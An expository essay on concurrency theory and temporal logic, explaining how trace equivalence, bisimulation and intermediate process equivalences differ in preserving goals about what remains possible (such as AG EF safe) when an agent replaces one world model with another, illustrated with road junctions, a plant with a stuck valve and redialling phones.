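# Goals about what remains possible, and which comparisons of world models preserve them

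## World models, traces and branches

Goals about what remains possible depend on which options stay open, not only on which events take place. For example, a hiker may want to be able to turn back at every point of a route, and an engineer may want a plant's operators to be able to shut it down from any condition it can reach. These goals can be met even if the hiker never turns back and the operators never shut the plant down.

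Economists discuss such goals in terms of flexibility and option value, but the most exact vocabulary for them comes from computer science, because people who write and check programs have to state what a system should do when more than one thing can happen next. That vocabulary starts from a description of a world's possible states and the steps between them.

### States, steps and traces

A world model here is a set of states together with the steps that lead from one state to another. Each step has a label for what an onlooker can observe when it happens. Computer scientists call this a labelled transition system. Such systems can describe many kinds of things. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum*, gives as examples a machine, an elementary particle, a communication protocol, a network of falling dominoes and a chess player. A step s —a→ t means that something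 labelled a can happen in state s and lead to state t. Several steps may lead out of one state, even several with the same label. The definition does not specify who or what picks among them, or how likely each one is.

A run is a chain of steps from the starting state, each beginning where the last one ended. Its trace is the sequence of labels along it, in order. An observer who sees labels but not states sees only the trace. Unfinished runs also count, including the run with no steps, whose trace is the empty sequence, ε.

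Two very small models show what a trace leaves out. A driver leaves home and comes to a fork, from which one road goes north and another goes south. The label a stands for driving to the fork, b for taking the north road and c for taking the south road. In the *open junction*, both roads are open when the driver arrives. In the *closed junction*, a road crew closes one of the two before the driver gets there, sometimes the north road and sometimes the south road, and the driver cannot tell from home which it will be. With a dot for "and then" and a plus for a choice, the two models are:

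- open junction: a.(b + c)
- closed junction: a.b + a.c

The expressions for the two junctions differ only in where the plus sign stands. In the open junction, a single a-step leads from home to a fork state where both b and c are possible. In the closed junction, two alternative a-steps lead from home, one to a fork state where only b is possible and the other to a fork state where only c is possible.

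Before the driver leaves home, the trace is ε in both models. After one step it is a. Two different runs of the closed junction produce this trace, but a set counts it once. After two steps the trace is ab or ac, and the trip is over. Both models therefore have the trace set {ε, a, ab, ac}, and models with the same trace set are trace equivalent. A driver who logged every move could not learn from the log which model is true, however many trips it covered. Marking where each trip ended would not help, because the finished trips are ab and ac in both models. Recording a barrier across the road would help, but it would change the labels, and the two models would then have different traces.

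This pair is a standard teaching example. Mennicke's (2025) Dresden lecture course, *Concurrency Theory*, illustrates it with a vending machine. In one version, the customer puts in a coin and can then choose coffee or tea. In the other, the machine settles on one of the two as soon as the coin goes in. The general form is the equation a.x + a.y = a.(x + y), which means that it makes no difference whether the choice comes before or after the step a. Van Glabbeek tabulates which equations hold under which way of comparing models, and this one holds in full generality only when models are compared by their traces.

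### Matching the branches

A stricter comparison looks at what is possible from each state along the way. Take a relation R that matches some states of one model with some states of another. R is a bisimulation if, whenever it matches s with t,

1. for every step s —x→ s′ there is a step t —x→ t′ with the same label, and R matches s′ with t′;
2. for every step t —x→ t′ there is a step s —x→ s′ with the same label, and R matches s′ with t′.

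Two models are bisimilar if some bisimulation matches their starting states. This means that any step possible in either model can be matched by a step in the other, and the same holds for the states they reach.

No bisimulation relates the two junctions, and the argument takes only a few steps.

1. Suppose that some bisimulation R matches home in the open junction with home in the closed junction.
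2. The open junction has an a-step from home to its fork. The closed junction must answer with an a-step of its own, and R must match the two states in which these steps end.
3. The closed junction has two possible answers. It can go to the fork state where only the north road is open, or to the one where only the south road is open.
4. The north-only state fails, because the driver at the open fork can take c and the driver at the north-only fork cannot.
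5. The south-only state fails in the same way on b.

Both answers fail, so R does not exist. The matching fails in only one direction, however. The open junction can copy every move of the closed junction if home is matched with home and both restricted forks are matched with the open one. Computer scientists call a one-way matching like this a simulation. The closed junction has no open fork, and comparing traces does not reveal this difference.

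Two models with the same traces can each allow a choice that the other doesn't. *Deciding All Behavioral Equivalences at Once* (Bisping, Jansen and Nestmann, 2022) starts from one such pair, a.(b + c) + a.d and a.(b + d) + a.(c + d). Only the first model can reach a choice between b and c, and only the second can reach a choice between b and d.

Bisimulation does not depend on how a model happens to be drawn. Mennicke compares a model with a single state, where the action *a* always leads back to that state, with a model that takes one *a*-step before entering such a loop. The models have different numbers of states but are bisimilar. Loops are also why the definition asks for a relation in which every pair of states passes the test at once. A loop has no last step to work backwards from, so trying to prove two states equivalent by first proving their successors equivalent would never end.

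A mechanical method avoids this trouble. It starts by pairing every state with every state, then removes each pair in which one state has a step that the other cannot match with a step to a state still paired with the first step's destination. It repeats this until no more pairs can be removed. On the junctions, the first pass separates the open fork from both restricted forks, because different roads lead out of them. The second pass separates the two homes. For models with finitely many steps out of each state, the remaining pairs are exactly the bisimilar ones.

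Van Glabbeek's paper orders eleven equivalences from the literature by how many models each treats as the same. Trace equivalence is the coarsest and bisimulation the finest, and some of the nine between them are not comparable with each other. (His later full version, *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*, has fifteen.) He explains most of them by imagining an observer in front of a black box. An observer who only reads labels off a display can compare models only by their traces; Bisping, in the draft thesis chapter *Context*, describes this observer as "oblivious to possibilities and decisions". An observer who can also block some of the steps, and notice when the box has stalled, can tell the two junctions apart. If every road but the north one is blocked, the closed junction sometimes gets stuck at the fork and the open junction never does. Other observers can copy the box in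 the middle of a run and try a different continuation on each copy. Van Glabbeek does not choose one equivalence as the best, because he thinks the important aspects of a system's behaviour depend on its surroundings "and on the interests of the particular user". He therefore wants the theory to establish which comparison suits which application.

### Formulas about time

Bisimulation compares whole models. Stating a single goal requires a language for describing the future, and that language again involves a choice between runs and branches. Amir Pnueli had brought temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually", into the study of programs in the late 1970s. Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, found that his colleagues were reading the same symbols in two ways. Some thought of time as a line, on which only one future will actually occur, so every statement about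 the future is about that one. Others thought of time as a tree in which all possible futures are equally real. On a line, "p will happen sometime" and "it is not the case that p never happens" mean the same thing. In a tree, Lamport takes "sometime" to require p in every possible future, while "not never" requires p in at least one. The two views agree if each state has at most one next state, because the only possible future is then the real one.

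A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a single run, and it holds in a model when it is true of all the model's runs. A formula of computation tree logic (CTL) is true or false of a state and describes the tree of continuations from that state. Each temporal operator in CTL has a letter in front of it, A for "on every continuation" or E for "on some continuation".

Both logics usually put the labels on states instead of steps. In *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986) define a model as a finite set of states, a relation for the possible transitions, and a list of the basic statements true in each state. They also require every state to have a successor, so that runs never stop. In the junction models, the starting state is labelled "home", every state that a leads to is labelled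 "fork", and the far ends of the roads, where the driver stays for ever, are labelled "north" or "south". A bisimulation between such models must match only states with the same labels, and the two junctions fail to match for the same reason as before. Unfolding a model from its starting state gives its computation tree. The tree of the open junction has a trunk from home to the fork and divides there, while the tree of the closed junction divides at home. Both trees have the same sequences of labels along their branches from root to tip.

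Four formulas are enough to get started. The letter p stands for any basic statement, such as "the plant is safe".

- G p, in LTL: "always p". On this run, p is true now and at every later moment.
- F p, in LTL: "eventually p". On this run, p is true now or at some later moment.
- EF p, in CTL: "p is possible". Some continuation from this state leads to a state where p is true.
- AG EF p, in CTL: "p always remains possible". On every continuation, every state along the way is one from which some further continuation leads to p.

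AG EF p means that a state satisfying p always remains reachable, which does not guarantee that p will keep happening. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) illustrate the difference with a two-state model in which only one state satisfies p and a run may stay in the other forever. AG EF p is true in this model because the state satisfying p can be reached from both states. "On every run, p is true again and again" is false because a run can stay forever in the state where p is false. The hiker's goal is similar to AG EF p, since never turning back does not violate it. Gordon's Cambridge lecture notes include a short proof that no LTL formula expresses "can always reach a state satisfying p".

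Computer scientists have disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Lamport thought the linear view was better for reasoning about concurrent programs, in which several activities are under way at once, and the branching view was better for nondeterministic programs, in which a single state allows several next steps. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, thought his comparison of two particular logics did not support so broad a conclusion. They granted that statements about all of a program's runs are generally enough for checking a program that already exists. But they thought a complete specification of a program with real choices must also ensure that the alternative runs are available, which resembles keeping options open.

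### A goal and a new map

Suppose the driver wants both roads to be available on arrival at the fork. In CTL this is AG(fork → (EF north ∧ EF south)), which means that at every fork state the driver can reach, some continuation leads north and some leads south. The goal holds on the driver's map, which is the open junction. Then the driver gets a better map, the closed junction, which includes the road crew.

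The driver defined the goal on the states of the old map, so it has to be reinterpreted on the new one. The natural way to do this, and usually the only one that observation can support, is to match the maps by what they predict. Whatever follows the log entry a on the old map then corresponds to whatever follows a on the new map. The maps match perfectly by this test because they allow exactly the same runs. Yet the old fork satisfies EF north ∧ EF south, and neither of the two fork states on the new map does. Perhaps the driver should conclude that the goal was never achievable. Or perhaps the procedure replaces the goal with a weaker one, such as "get to the fork, and then go north or south", which the closed junction satisfies on every trip. The driver could not detect this replacement from the logbook.

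The same can happen to any agent that holds a goal in one model of the world and then adopts a better one. What happens to its goals about which options stay open if it matches the two models only on the runs they allow?

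## Goals that a record of runs cannot show

An agent that matches models only on their runs can lose such a goal completely, even though it expects exactly the same runs as before. A plant with three conditions is enough to show this. The plant starts up and then works in a condition that its instruments report as "risky". It can stay in that condition, or it can shut down into a condition that the instruments report as "safe". The first model has these steps:

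- start → risky
- risky → risky, and risky → safe
- safe → safe

The second model has all of these steps and one extra state. Sometimes the shutdown valve is already stuck when the plant starts up, and the instruments do not register this. A plant with a stuck valve therefore also has the label "risky", but it can never shut down:

- start → stuck
- stuck → stuck

These two models form the *trap pair*. A trap state is one from which no run leads to the desired state. The second model contains a trap state that looks like the ordinary risky state.

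Both models allow the same traces. In the first model, a run that shuts down produces "start", then "risky" one or more times, then "safe" forever. A run that never shuts down produces "start" and then "risky" forever. The second model has the same runs plus one that enters the stuck state. That run also produces "start" and then "risky" forever, so it adds no new trace. An operator who keeps reading "risky" in the log can't tell whether the valve is stuck or the plant hasn't shut down yet.

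The goal AG EF safe says that a safe state always remains reachable. It is true in the first model, because the starting state has a step to the risky state, the risky state has a step to the safe one, and the safe state is already safe. It is false in the second model, because a run can reach the stuck state, from which no safe state is reachable. This confusion can arise only when the same history can lead to two different states with the same label, so it cannot arise in a deterministic model, where the history fixes the state.

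### Why no formula about runs can state the goal

The trap pair gives a short proof that no LTL formula expresses AG EF safe.

1. Whether an LTL formula is true of a run depends only on the labels along that run.
2. Whether it holds in a whole model, that is, on all of the model's runs, therefore depends only on the model's set of traces.
3. The two models of the trap pair have the same set of traces, so every LTL formula holds in both or in neither.
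4. AG EF safe holds in the first model and fails in the second. No LTL formula can therefore be equivalent to it.

A longer formula, or even an infinite list of formulas, would not distinguish the two models, because each formula would be true in both or false in both.

Lamport proved a result of this kind in 1980 by a different route, comparing a smaller model with a larger one. Suppose a statement P is true in state p and false in state q. In the smaller model, the only run from q stays there forever, and every run from any other state goes to p and stays there. The larger model adds one run, which goes from q straight to p and stays there. In the branching sense, "not never P" holds at every state of the larger model but fails at q in the smaller one. Any linear formula that is true of all the runs in the larger model is also true of all the runs in the smaller one, because the larger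 model includes all of the smaller model's runs. So no linear formula holds at every state of exactly the same models as "not never P". Lamport counted a formula as valid in a model only if it held at every state. His result therefore concerns the requirement that P can still come true from every state, which AG EF P expresses.

Emerson and Halpern accepted the mathematics but objected to the models. In Lamport's larger model, a run can stay at q forever or go straight from q to p, but it cannot stay at q for one step and then go to p. What can happen next therefore depends on how long the run has been at q. Lamport had wanted the future to depend only on the current state, but his formal condition was too weak to guarantee that. The missing condition is *fusion closure*, which requires that if two runs pass through the same state, following one up to that state and the other from there on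 also gives a run. Any model made of states and steps satisfies it.

Their repaired proof uses such a model. P is false in its first state, which has a step to itself and a step to a second state. P is true in the second state, and a run that reaches it stays there. Deleting the second state leaves only the loop at the first. EF P is true at the first state before the deletion and false after it. Every remaining run was also a run of the larger model, so any linear formula that was true of all runs is still true of all runs. This leads to the same contradiction as in Lamport's proof. The new proof also covers a richer linear logic, with operators for "at the next moment" and "until", which Lamport's logic lacked.

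Both of these proofs remove runs, so the two models in each proof have different traces, and the result is weaker than what the trap pair shows. For example, Emerson and Halpern's proof shows that no LTL formula expresses EF safe, the goal that a safe state is reachable from the start. But the set of traces still determines whether EF safe holds, because it holds exactly when "safe" occurs in some trace. Its opposite, "no run ever reaches a safe state", is an ordinary LTL claim. Emerson and Halpern listed this as a weakness of linear logic. A language that can only make claims about all runs often cannot express the opposite of a claim it can make. For AG EF safe, even a complete list of traces does not determine whether the goal holds.

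They also gave the example of a program that serves several keyboards. The process for each keyboard should be able to wait forever, in case nobody types, and should also be able to receive a character and deal with it. The natural linear requirement is that on every run the process either waits forever or eventually turns to a character. But a degenerate program in which the process cannot wait forever also satisfies this requirement. Adding a requirement that uses the branching operator E excludes such programs.

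### The most that a goal can require

Matching models by their traces does not preserve every goal about possibilities. Bisimulation comes close to doing so, and two theorems make this precise.

Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner studied a small logic for labelled steps. Its formulas are built from ⊤, which is always true, using "not", "and" and ⟨a⟩. The formula ⟨a⟩φ is true in a state if some a-step leads from it to a state where φ is true. Its counterpart [a]φ is true if every a-step leads to a state where φ is true. The open junction satisfies ⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩⊤ ∧ ⟨c⟩⊤), but the closed junction does not. This formula means that the driver can get to a fork where both roads are open. Hennessy and Milner proved that if each state has only finitely many next steps, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas.

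One half of the proof is easy. If a formula ⟨a⟩φ is true in a state because of some step, any bisimilar state has a matching step and so satisfies the formula too. The other half shows how to turn a step that has no match into a goal that is true in one state and false in the other.

1. Suppose that s and t satisfy the same formulas, and that s has an a-step to s′.
2. Suppose also that t cannot answer with an a-step to any state that satisfies the same formulas as s′. Let t₁, …, tₙ be all the states that t can reach by an a-step.
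3. For each tᵢ there is then a formula φᵢ that is true in s′ and false in tᵢ.
4. The formula ⟨a⟩(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) is true in s and false in t, which contradicts the first step.

So the relation "satisfies the same formulas" is itself a bisimulation. The argument uses finiteness in step 4, where it joins one formula for each possible answer.

Each formula of this logic covers only a fixed number of steps ahead, so none expresses AG EF safe. Goals without a time limit can be expressed in CTL*, which Emerson and Halpern used to compare the linear and branching views. CTL* allows an A or an E in front of any linear formula, so it covers both LTL and CTL. Browne, Clarke and Grumberg (1988) showed that if some CTL* formula distinguishes two finite models, then some CTL formula does too. They proved this by constructing, for any finite model, a CTL formula that characterises it up to an equivalence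 similar to bisimulation, because one model may be a trivial unrolling of another.

CTL* can still state things that CTL cannot. Emerson and Halpern's example is "on every run, P is at some point true twice in a row". They built two series of models, one in which this is true and one in which it is false, so that no CTL formula of length up to i separates the i-th model of one series from the i-th model of the other. For each pair, some longer CTL formula separates the two models, but no single CTL formula does so for every pair. When an agent checks whether a match between two models is good enough, it matters only whether some formula separates those two models, not whether one formula expresses the goal for all models.

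The two theorems show that bisimilar models satisfy the same CTL* goals, and that any two finite models that are not bisimilar differ on at least one CTL goal. Any looser comparison of finite models will therefore match some that differ on such a goal.

A slightly looser match is enough if goals never mention the next moment. For this case, Browne and colleagues defined *stuttering equivalence*, which ignores how many steps a model spends among states that count as the same. Van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka (2009) extended the result from finite to infinite models in *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection*. They also found that the usual treatment of models that can stop does not distinguish a state with no next state from one that repeats forever. This makes no difference to AG EF safe, since a model cannot reach a safe state from an unsafe state of either kind. It does matter when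 an engineer connects the model to others, because a part that has stopped can block the whole.

Bisimulation ignores the number of identical options, which a cautious person may care about. A plant with two interchangeable shutdown valves is bisimilar to a plant with one, as long as the labels don't identify which valve closes. Van Glabbeek mentions a finer comparison, tree semantics, which would distinguish the two plants.

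### How much matching each goal needs

Most goals can be preserved by an equivalence much coarser than bisimulation. Each equivalence between trace equivalence and bisimulation preserves its own set of formulas, and *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Strong Process Semantics* (de Frutos Escrig, Gregorio Rodríguez and colleagues, 2013) gives the largest such set for each. One equivalence is finer than another exactly when its set contains the other's. One can therefore find what a goal requires by looking for the coarsest equivalence that preserves it.

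Trace equivalence is enough to preserve the goal EF safe. Both models of the trap pair satisfy this goal, and so does every other model with the same traces.

Preserving the goal "after a, b is always available" requires *failures equivalence*, which records, for each trace, which sets of next steps a model may be unable to take after it. The driver who insists on the north road has this goal, written [a]⟨b⟩⊤, and it fails exactly when the model may be unable to take b after a. This can happen at the closed junction a.b + a.c but not at the open junction a.(b + c), so failures equivalence separates them. Simulation in both directions does not preserve the goal, because a.(b + c) and a.(b + c) + a.c can each simulate the other, but only the first guarantees the north road.

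"After a, b and c are always both available" joins two goals of the previous kind, so failures equivalence preserves it. This covers the driver who wants both roads open on every arrival. "After a, b and c *can* both be available" is harder to preserve. Suppose the road crew sometimes stays at home, which gives the model a.b + a.c + a.(b + c). On some trips the driver finds both roads open, which never happens at the closed junction. But the two models can refuse the same things. After a, each can refuse b and each can refuse c, but neither can refuse both. *Readiness equivalence* separates them because it records exactly which steps are available instead of which may be missing. Two-way simulation also separates them. Neither equivalence is finer than the other, so this goal has no single weakest match.

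The trap pair is no harder a case than the driver's wish for the north road, because safety is one step from the ordinary risky state, and failures equivalence detects that this step is missing from the stuck state. Traps are harder to detect when the way out is longer and the same next steps are available in the trap as in a good state.

*Liveness, Fairness and Impossible Futures*, by van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve, uses a trap of this kind as its main example. Pete has a phone that redials a number until it connects. According to the manual, every attempt may succeed. But the real phone has a bug that can corrupt its data while it redials, and every later attempt then fails. When Pete complains, the company that certified the phone replies that the real phone and the one in the manual are equivalent under *ready simulation*. In this comparison, each model must be able to copy every step of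 the other, and matched states must offer the same next steps. Pete's complaint is justified, even though ready simulation is among the strictest comparisons in van Glabbeek's order. The two phones count as equivalent because a corrupt phone lets him dial and then fails, which a good phone can also do.

Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve use *impossible futures* to capture what Pete wants. A model has the impossible future (σ, G), where σ is a sequence of labels and G is a set of sequences, if some run with trace σ ends in a state from which no sequence in G is possible. The buggy phone, unlike the phone in the manual, has the impossible future (try fail, {try connect}), because after one failed attempt it may be in a state where trying again cannot lead to a connection.

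The matching goal, AGEF(σ, G), is that after every run with trace σ, at least one sequence in G is still possible. A model meets this goal exactly when (σ, G) is not one of its impossible futures. So an equivalence preserves all goals of this form if and only if it never equates two models with different impossible futures. If G contains only single steps, impossible futures give the same information that failures equivalence uses.

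Two phone shops give a smaller example of the difference. Here a stands for buying a phone, d for dialling and c for connecting. In the first shop every phone is unreliable, so a call may or may not connect: a.(d.c + d). The second shop also sells some phones that never connect: a.(d.c + d) + a.d. In both shops, a customer who has bought a phone can always dial, and the call may or may not connect. The shops have the same traces, refusals and available next steps, and each can simulate the other, even under ready simulation. But only the first shop meets the goal AGEF(a, {dc}), that every phone could connect on its first call.

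Impossible futures is exactly the comparison needed to preserve the whole family of goals, but a slightly weaker one, *fair testing*, is enough for the simplest goal. Fair testing runs a model alongside a tester that can give a success signal. The model passes if the signal can still occur from every state the two can reach together. This is an AG EF condition, and van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve's results imply that fair testing preserves "safe always remains reachable". It does not preserve goals that prescribe a longer route. In a variant of their phone example, frantic redialling can repair the corrupt data. A connection then always remains reachable, and the phone is equivalent under fair testing to the one in the manual. Pete is still unhappy, because his next attempt is sometimes certain to fail.

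Fair testing has another drawback. Suppose the equation X = d.X + d.c describes a phone that can dial and return to its initial state, or dial and then connect. The obvious solution is a phone that can always still connect. Under fair testing, a phone that may become corrupt on the first call and then dial forever without connecting also solves the equation, even though fair testing distinguishes the two phones. The equation therefore does not determine whether the phone can lose the ability to connect. Van Glabbeek and Voorhoeve show, under mild conditions, that impossible futures give the coarsest comparison that avoids this problem and still preserves at least one genuine AGEF goal.

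They also looked at models as parts of larger systems, where the comparison must remain valid after an engineer connects the parts and hides some of their steps. The fine gradations then disappear, and only four kinds of equivalence remain:

- Some preserve all AGEF goals, as bisimulation does in the version that ignores hidden steps.
- Some preserve exactly the goals that a fair test can check.
- Some preserve only safety goals, which require that something bad never happens. Trace equivalence is one of these.
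- Some preserve none of these goals except trivial ones. The standard version of failures equivalence ends up here, because it stops recording what a model cannot do once the model may take hidden steps forever.

If an agent builds its world model from parts and compares the parts by their traces, the comparison preserves its prohibitions but not its goals about what should remain possible.

Bisimulation becomes necessary when goals about possibility are nested. A third shop, a.(d.c + d) + a.d.c, sells the unreliable phones and also some perfect ones, on which every call can connect. Unlike the first shop, a.(d.c + d), it meets the goal that a customer can buy a phone on which connecting is possible after every dialling, written ⟨a⟩[d]⟨c⟩⊤. Yet the two shops have the same impossible futures. They are also equivalent under *2-nested simulation*, in which matched states must also be able to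 simulate each other. This is the strictest comparison below bisimulation in van Glabbeek's order, so only bisimulation in that order separates the shops. The same pattern without a time limit is EF AG EF safe, the goal of being able to reach a point after which safety always remains reachable. Someone who wants a decision to lead to a position from which no later mistake is fatal has a goal of this kind.

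| Goal | Formula | Weakest match that preserves it | Models that weaker matches confuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe is reachable from the start | EF safe | Trace equivalence | none needed |
| After a, b is always available | [a]⟨b⟩⊤ | Failures | a.(b + c) and a.b + a.c |
| After a, b and c can both be available | ⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩⊤ ∧ ⟨c⟩⊤) | Readiness, or two-way simulation | a.b + a.c and a.b + a.c + a.(b + c) |
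| Safe always remains reachable | AG EF safe | Fair testing | a phone that can always still connect, and one whose data may become corrupt |
| After a given history, one of certain continuations is always possible | AGEF(σ, G) | Impossible futures | a.(d.c + d) and a.(d.c + d) + a.d |
| Goals about possibility inside other such goals | ⟨a⟩[d]⟨c⟩⊤, EF AG EF safe | Bisimulation, for the whole family | a.(d.c + d) and a.(d.c + d) + a.d.c |

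## When traces do carry the missing information

Two models with the same traces can differ in what remains possible only if, in at least one of them, the same history can lead to states with different futures. If this can't happen in either model, an agent that matches models by their traces preserves every goal in the table above. Traces can also be enough if they record more than the labels used so far, or if the agent can assume something about which runs occur.

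### When the history fixes the state

Vaandrager (1991), in *Determinism → (event structure isomorphism = step sequence equivalence)*, calls a system deterministic if an action never leads from one state to two different states. His paper is about event structures, which describe activities that may happen at the same time, but the definition carries over to labelled transition systems. For deterministic systems, trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide, as do all the equivalences between them. The proof relates two states whenever they have the same traces. Vaandrager leaves it to the reader to check that this relation is a bisimulation, which takes four steps.

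1. Suppose that s and t have the same traces, and that s has an a-step to s′.
2. Then a is a trace of s and therefore of t, so t has an a-step to some state t′.
3. Because a leads from s only to s′, the traces of s′ are exactly the sequences that can follow a from s. The same holds for t′ and t.
4. So s′ and t′ have the same traces, and the relation matches them.

At the closed junction, step 3 fails. Both roads can follow a from home, but neither of the two fork states has both.

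In Vaandrager's sense, a system offering a choice between a and b is deterministic because its reaction to either request is fixed. This differs from the philosophical doctrine of determinism, which, according to a dictionary entry he quotes, holds that free will is an illusion. The open junction is deterministic in Vaandrager's sense even though nothing settles which way the driver will go. Goals about open options are therefore still meaningful in deterministic models.

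*Determinacy → (observation equivalence = trace equivalence)* (Engelfriet, 1985) shows that a condition weaker than determinism is enough. A process is *determinate* if, whenever the same experiment can lead to different states, those states are equivalent. For determinate processes, trace equivalence coincides with failures equivalence and with observation equivalence, a relative of bisimulation that ignores hidden steps.

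Both processes have to be determinate for traces to carry the missing information. Engelfriet found that failures equivalence preserves determinacy and trace equivalence does not. For example, the open and closed junctions have the same traces, but only the open one is determinate. A driver whose old map is determinate therefore can't conclude from matching traces that the new map is too. If the maps also match on what they can refuse, then the new map is determinate, and the two maps agree on every goal that observation equivalence preserves.

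An agent can also make its model deterministic without meaning to, by learning from logs and creating one state for each history. That state has every continuation of every real state the history could have led to, so the learned model never has fewer open routes than the world and may have more. The agent will build the open junction from logs of the closed one, and the plant without a stuck valve from logs of the plant with one.

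### When the trace names the whole state

Now suppose that each entry in the log names the state itself. Emerson and Halpern give the exact condition under which a set of infinite runs comes from a transition relation, a result that they take from an earlier paper by Emerson. The set must be fusion closed, which is the splicing condition from the previous section, and it must meet two more conditions:

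- *Suffix closure*: if a run is in the set, so is what remains of it after its first state.
- *Limit closure*: if every finite beginning of an infinite sequence is also the beginning of some run in the set, the infinite sequence is in the set.

We can then rebuild the relation by drawing a step from s to t whenever t comes directly after s in some run. This adds no new runs. If s₀, s₁, s₂, … is an infinite path along these steps, each step occurs in some run, and suffix closure gives a run in the set that begins with that step. Fusion closure lets us join these runs at the states they share, so for every n some run in the set begins with s₀, …, sₙ. Limit closure then puts the whole path in the set. With the relation, we can evaluate AG EF safe or any other CTL* formula.

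The requirement that traces record the state matters more here than the three closure conditions. In the trap pair, a log of full states would contain "stuck" for one plant and never for the other, so the mismatch would be visible. A log of labels contains "risky" for both. If we treat those labels as states, the runs of the plant with the trap, together with their suffixes, satisfy all three conditions, but the relation rebuilt from them is that of the plant without the trap.

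Passing the three tests is therefore no evidence that the labels capture the state, though failing them can be evidence that they don't. For example, if a valve always seizes after two readings of "risky", the logs would include shutdowns after one reading and after two, but never after three. Splicing two of these runs together gives a shutdown after three readings, so fusion closure fails, and an engineer could infer that "risky" omits part of the valve's state.

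With full states, checking a formula state by state can even lose information that checking it on traces keeps. In *Incompleteness of States w.r.t. Traces in Model Checking*, Giacobazzi and Ranzato treat the state-by-state check as a simplification of the trace-based one. Their example looks like the plant without a trap. A run may stay forever in its first state, called risky, or move to a second state, called safe, and remain there. Every run from the risky state satisfies "always risky, or eventually safe for good". The state-by-state version puts "on every continuation" in front of each operator, and it is false because not every run stays risky and not every run becomes safe. For the very general language they study, they prove that the only refinement of the state-based method that always agrees with the trace-based one is the trace-based method itself.

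### Fairness

A third way to make possibility visible in traces is to assume that a step that stays possible will eventually happen. Lamport's *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) defines *strong fairness* of a step as the condition that the step occurs if it is possible infinitely often. Engineers make such assumptions about schedulers and locks, for instance to rule out executions in which a process waits forever while others keep overtaking it.

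Apply this to the shutdown step in the trap pair.

1. In the plant without a trap, a run that reads "risky" forever could have shut down at every moment and never did. It is unfair, and the assumption removes it.
2. In the plant with a trap, a run in the stuck state also reads "risky" forever. Shutdown was never possible on this run, so it is fair and remains.
3. The fair runs of the two plants now have different traces, and the ordinary LTL goal F safe, "eventually safe", is true of one plant and false of the other.

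The difference shows only in infinite runs, since every finite log is still possible in both plants. Under the assumption, the fair runs of the plant without a trap are also no longer limit closed. Shutting down after any finite number of readings is fair, but the limit of these runs, in which the plant never shuts down, is not. The assumption may also be false of operators, since people who want to be able to shut a plant down often hope never to do it.

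Lamport avoids this last problem by using fairness as a tool for calculation. To check whether P is always possible in a model, we add a fairness condition that never excludes a finite beginning of a run, so every reachable state stays reachable. If P then happens infinitely often on every fair run, P was reachable from every reachable state of the original model, whether or not anyone believes the fairness condition. Lamport also cites a completeness result that, roughly, guarantees a suitable condition for specifications in his standard form whenever P is always possible. No such condition exists for the plant with a trap, because a run that has entered the stuck state must have some fair continuation, and none of its continuations reaches safety.

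A definition that he credits to Völzer and Varacca connects the two ideas more closely. Two players take turns adding finitely many states to a sequence, which must remain a possible beginning of a run. The second player wins if the resulting infinite sequence has a property L, and L is a fairness property of the model if the second player can always win. Suppose L is "safe again and again". In the plant without a trap, the second player wins by going to safe on every turn. In the plant with a trap, the first player opens with "start, stuck" and the second player loses. The same reasoning works in any model, so "P again and again" is a fairness property exactly when AG EF P is true.

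In *Proving What's Possible* (Computer Things, 2026), Hillel Wayne, a consultant on the mathematical specification of software, reports that the two languages he mainly uses, TLA+ and Alloy, have no built-in operator for possibility. He can check that a state is reachable by asking the tool to prove that it never occurs and looking for a counterexample, but this doesn't work for checking that a state always remains reachable. He suspects that he isn't used to noticing such properties in systems because his tools can't verify them.

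Probabilities can expose a trap sooner than fairness does. Suppose a working plant shuts down with probability ½ at each step, and one plant in ten has a stuck valve that prevents shutdown. After ten steps, about one working plant in a thousand still reads "risky", compared with about 101 in a thousand in the mixed population. The two models allow the same traces, but anyone with enough logs could tell them apart by frequency.

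### A definition of possibility on runs

No LTL formula means "always possibly P", but the property can still be defined using only runs. Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, proposes that P is always possible in a system if every finite beginning of an allowed run can be extended to an allowed run on which P occurs in the added part. Computer scientists call this kind of condition on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty.

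What it establishes depends on whether the runs record labels or full states. In the label traces of the trap pair, a beginning consists of "start", possibly followed by readings of "risky" and, after those, readings of "safe". Both models allow every such beginning to continue to "safe", though "start" on its own needs a reading of "risky" first. Judged by labels, then, safety is always possible in both plants. With full states, the beginning "start, stuck" has no extension that reaches safety, so the plant with a trap fails. Applied to labels, Lamport's definition in effect evaluates AG EF P on the model with one state per history.

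This is a problem for a remark in the same paper. Lamport writes that a system with a variable hidden has a possibility property if and only if the original system has it, provided that the property doesn't mention the variable. He therefore leaves hiding out of the rest of the paper. The plant with a trap tests this claim. We can describe it with two variables, the instrument reading and a bit that is 1 when the valve is stuck, and let P be "the reading is safe", which doesn't mention the bit.

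- With the bit visible, a run may begin with (start, 0) and (risky, 1). The bit then stays at 1 and the reading stays at "risky", so P is not always possible.
- With the bit hidden, the same run begins with "start, risky". This can continue with "safe", because some values of the bit, namely 0 throughout, make that an allowed run. The same goes for every other beginning, so P is always possible.

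By Lamport's definition, only one direction of the "if and only if" holds without further assumptions. If P is always possible with the variable visible, it is still always possible after the variable is hidden, because we can take an extension that reaches P and drop the variable from it. The converse needs a further assumption. It is enough that the visible history determines the hidden variable, which is the determinism condition again. Each visible beginning then corresponds to exactly one full beginning, so any extension of the visible beginning corresponds to an extension of the full one.

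### What a monitor can establish

Someone who watches a system run sees only finite pieces of one or several runs, not the system's full set of traces. Researchers in runtime verification study what a *monitor*, a program that reads a run as it happens and may issue a final verdict, can establish from those pieces.

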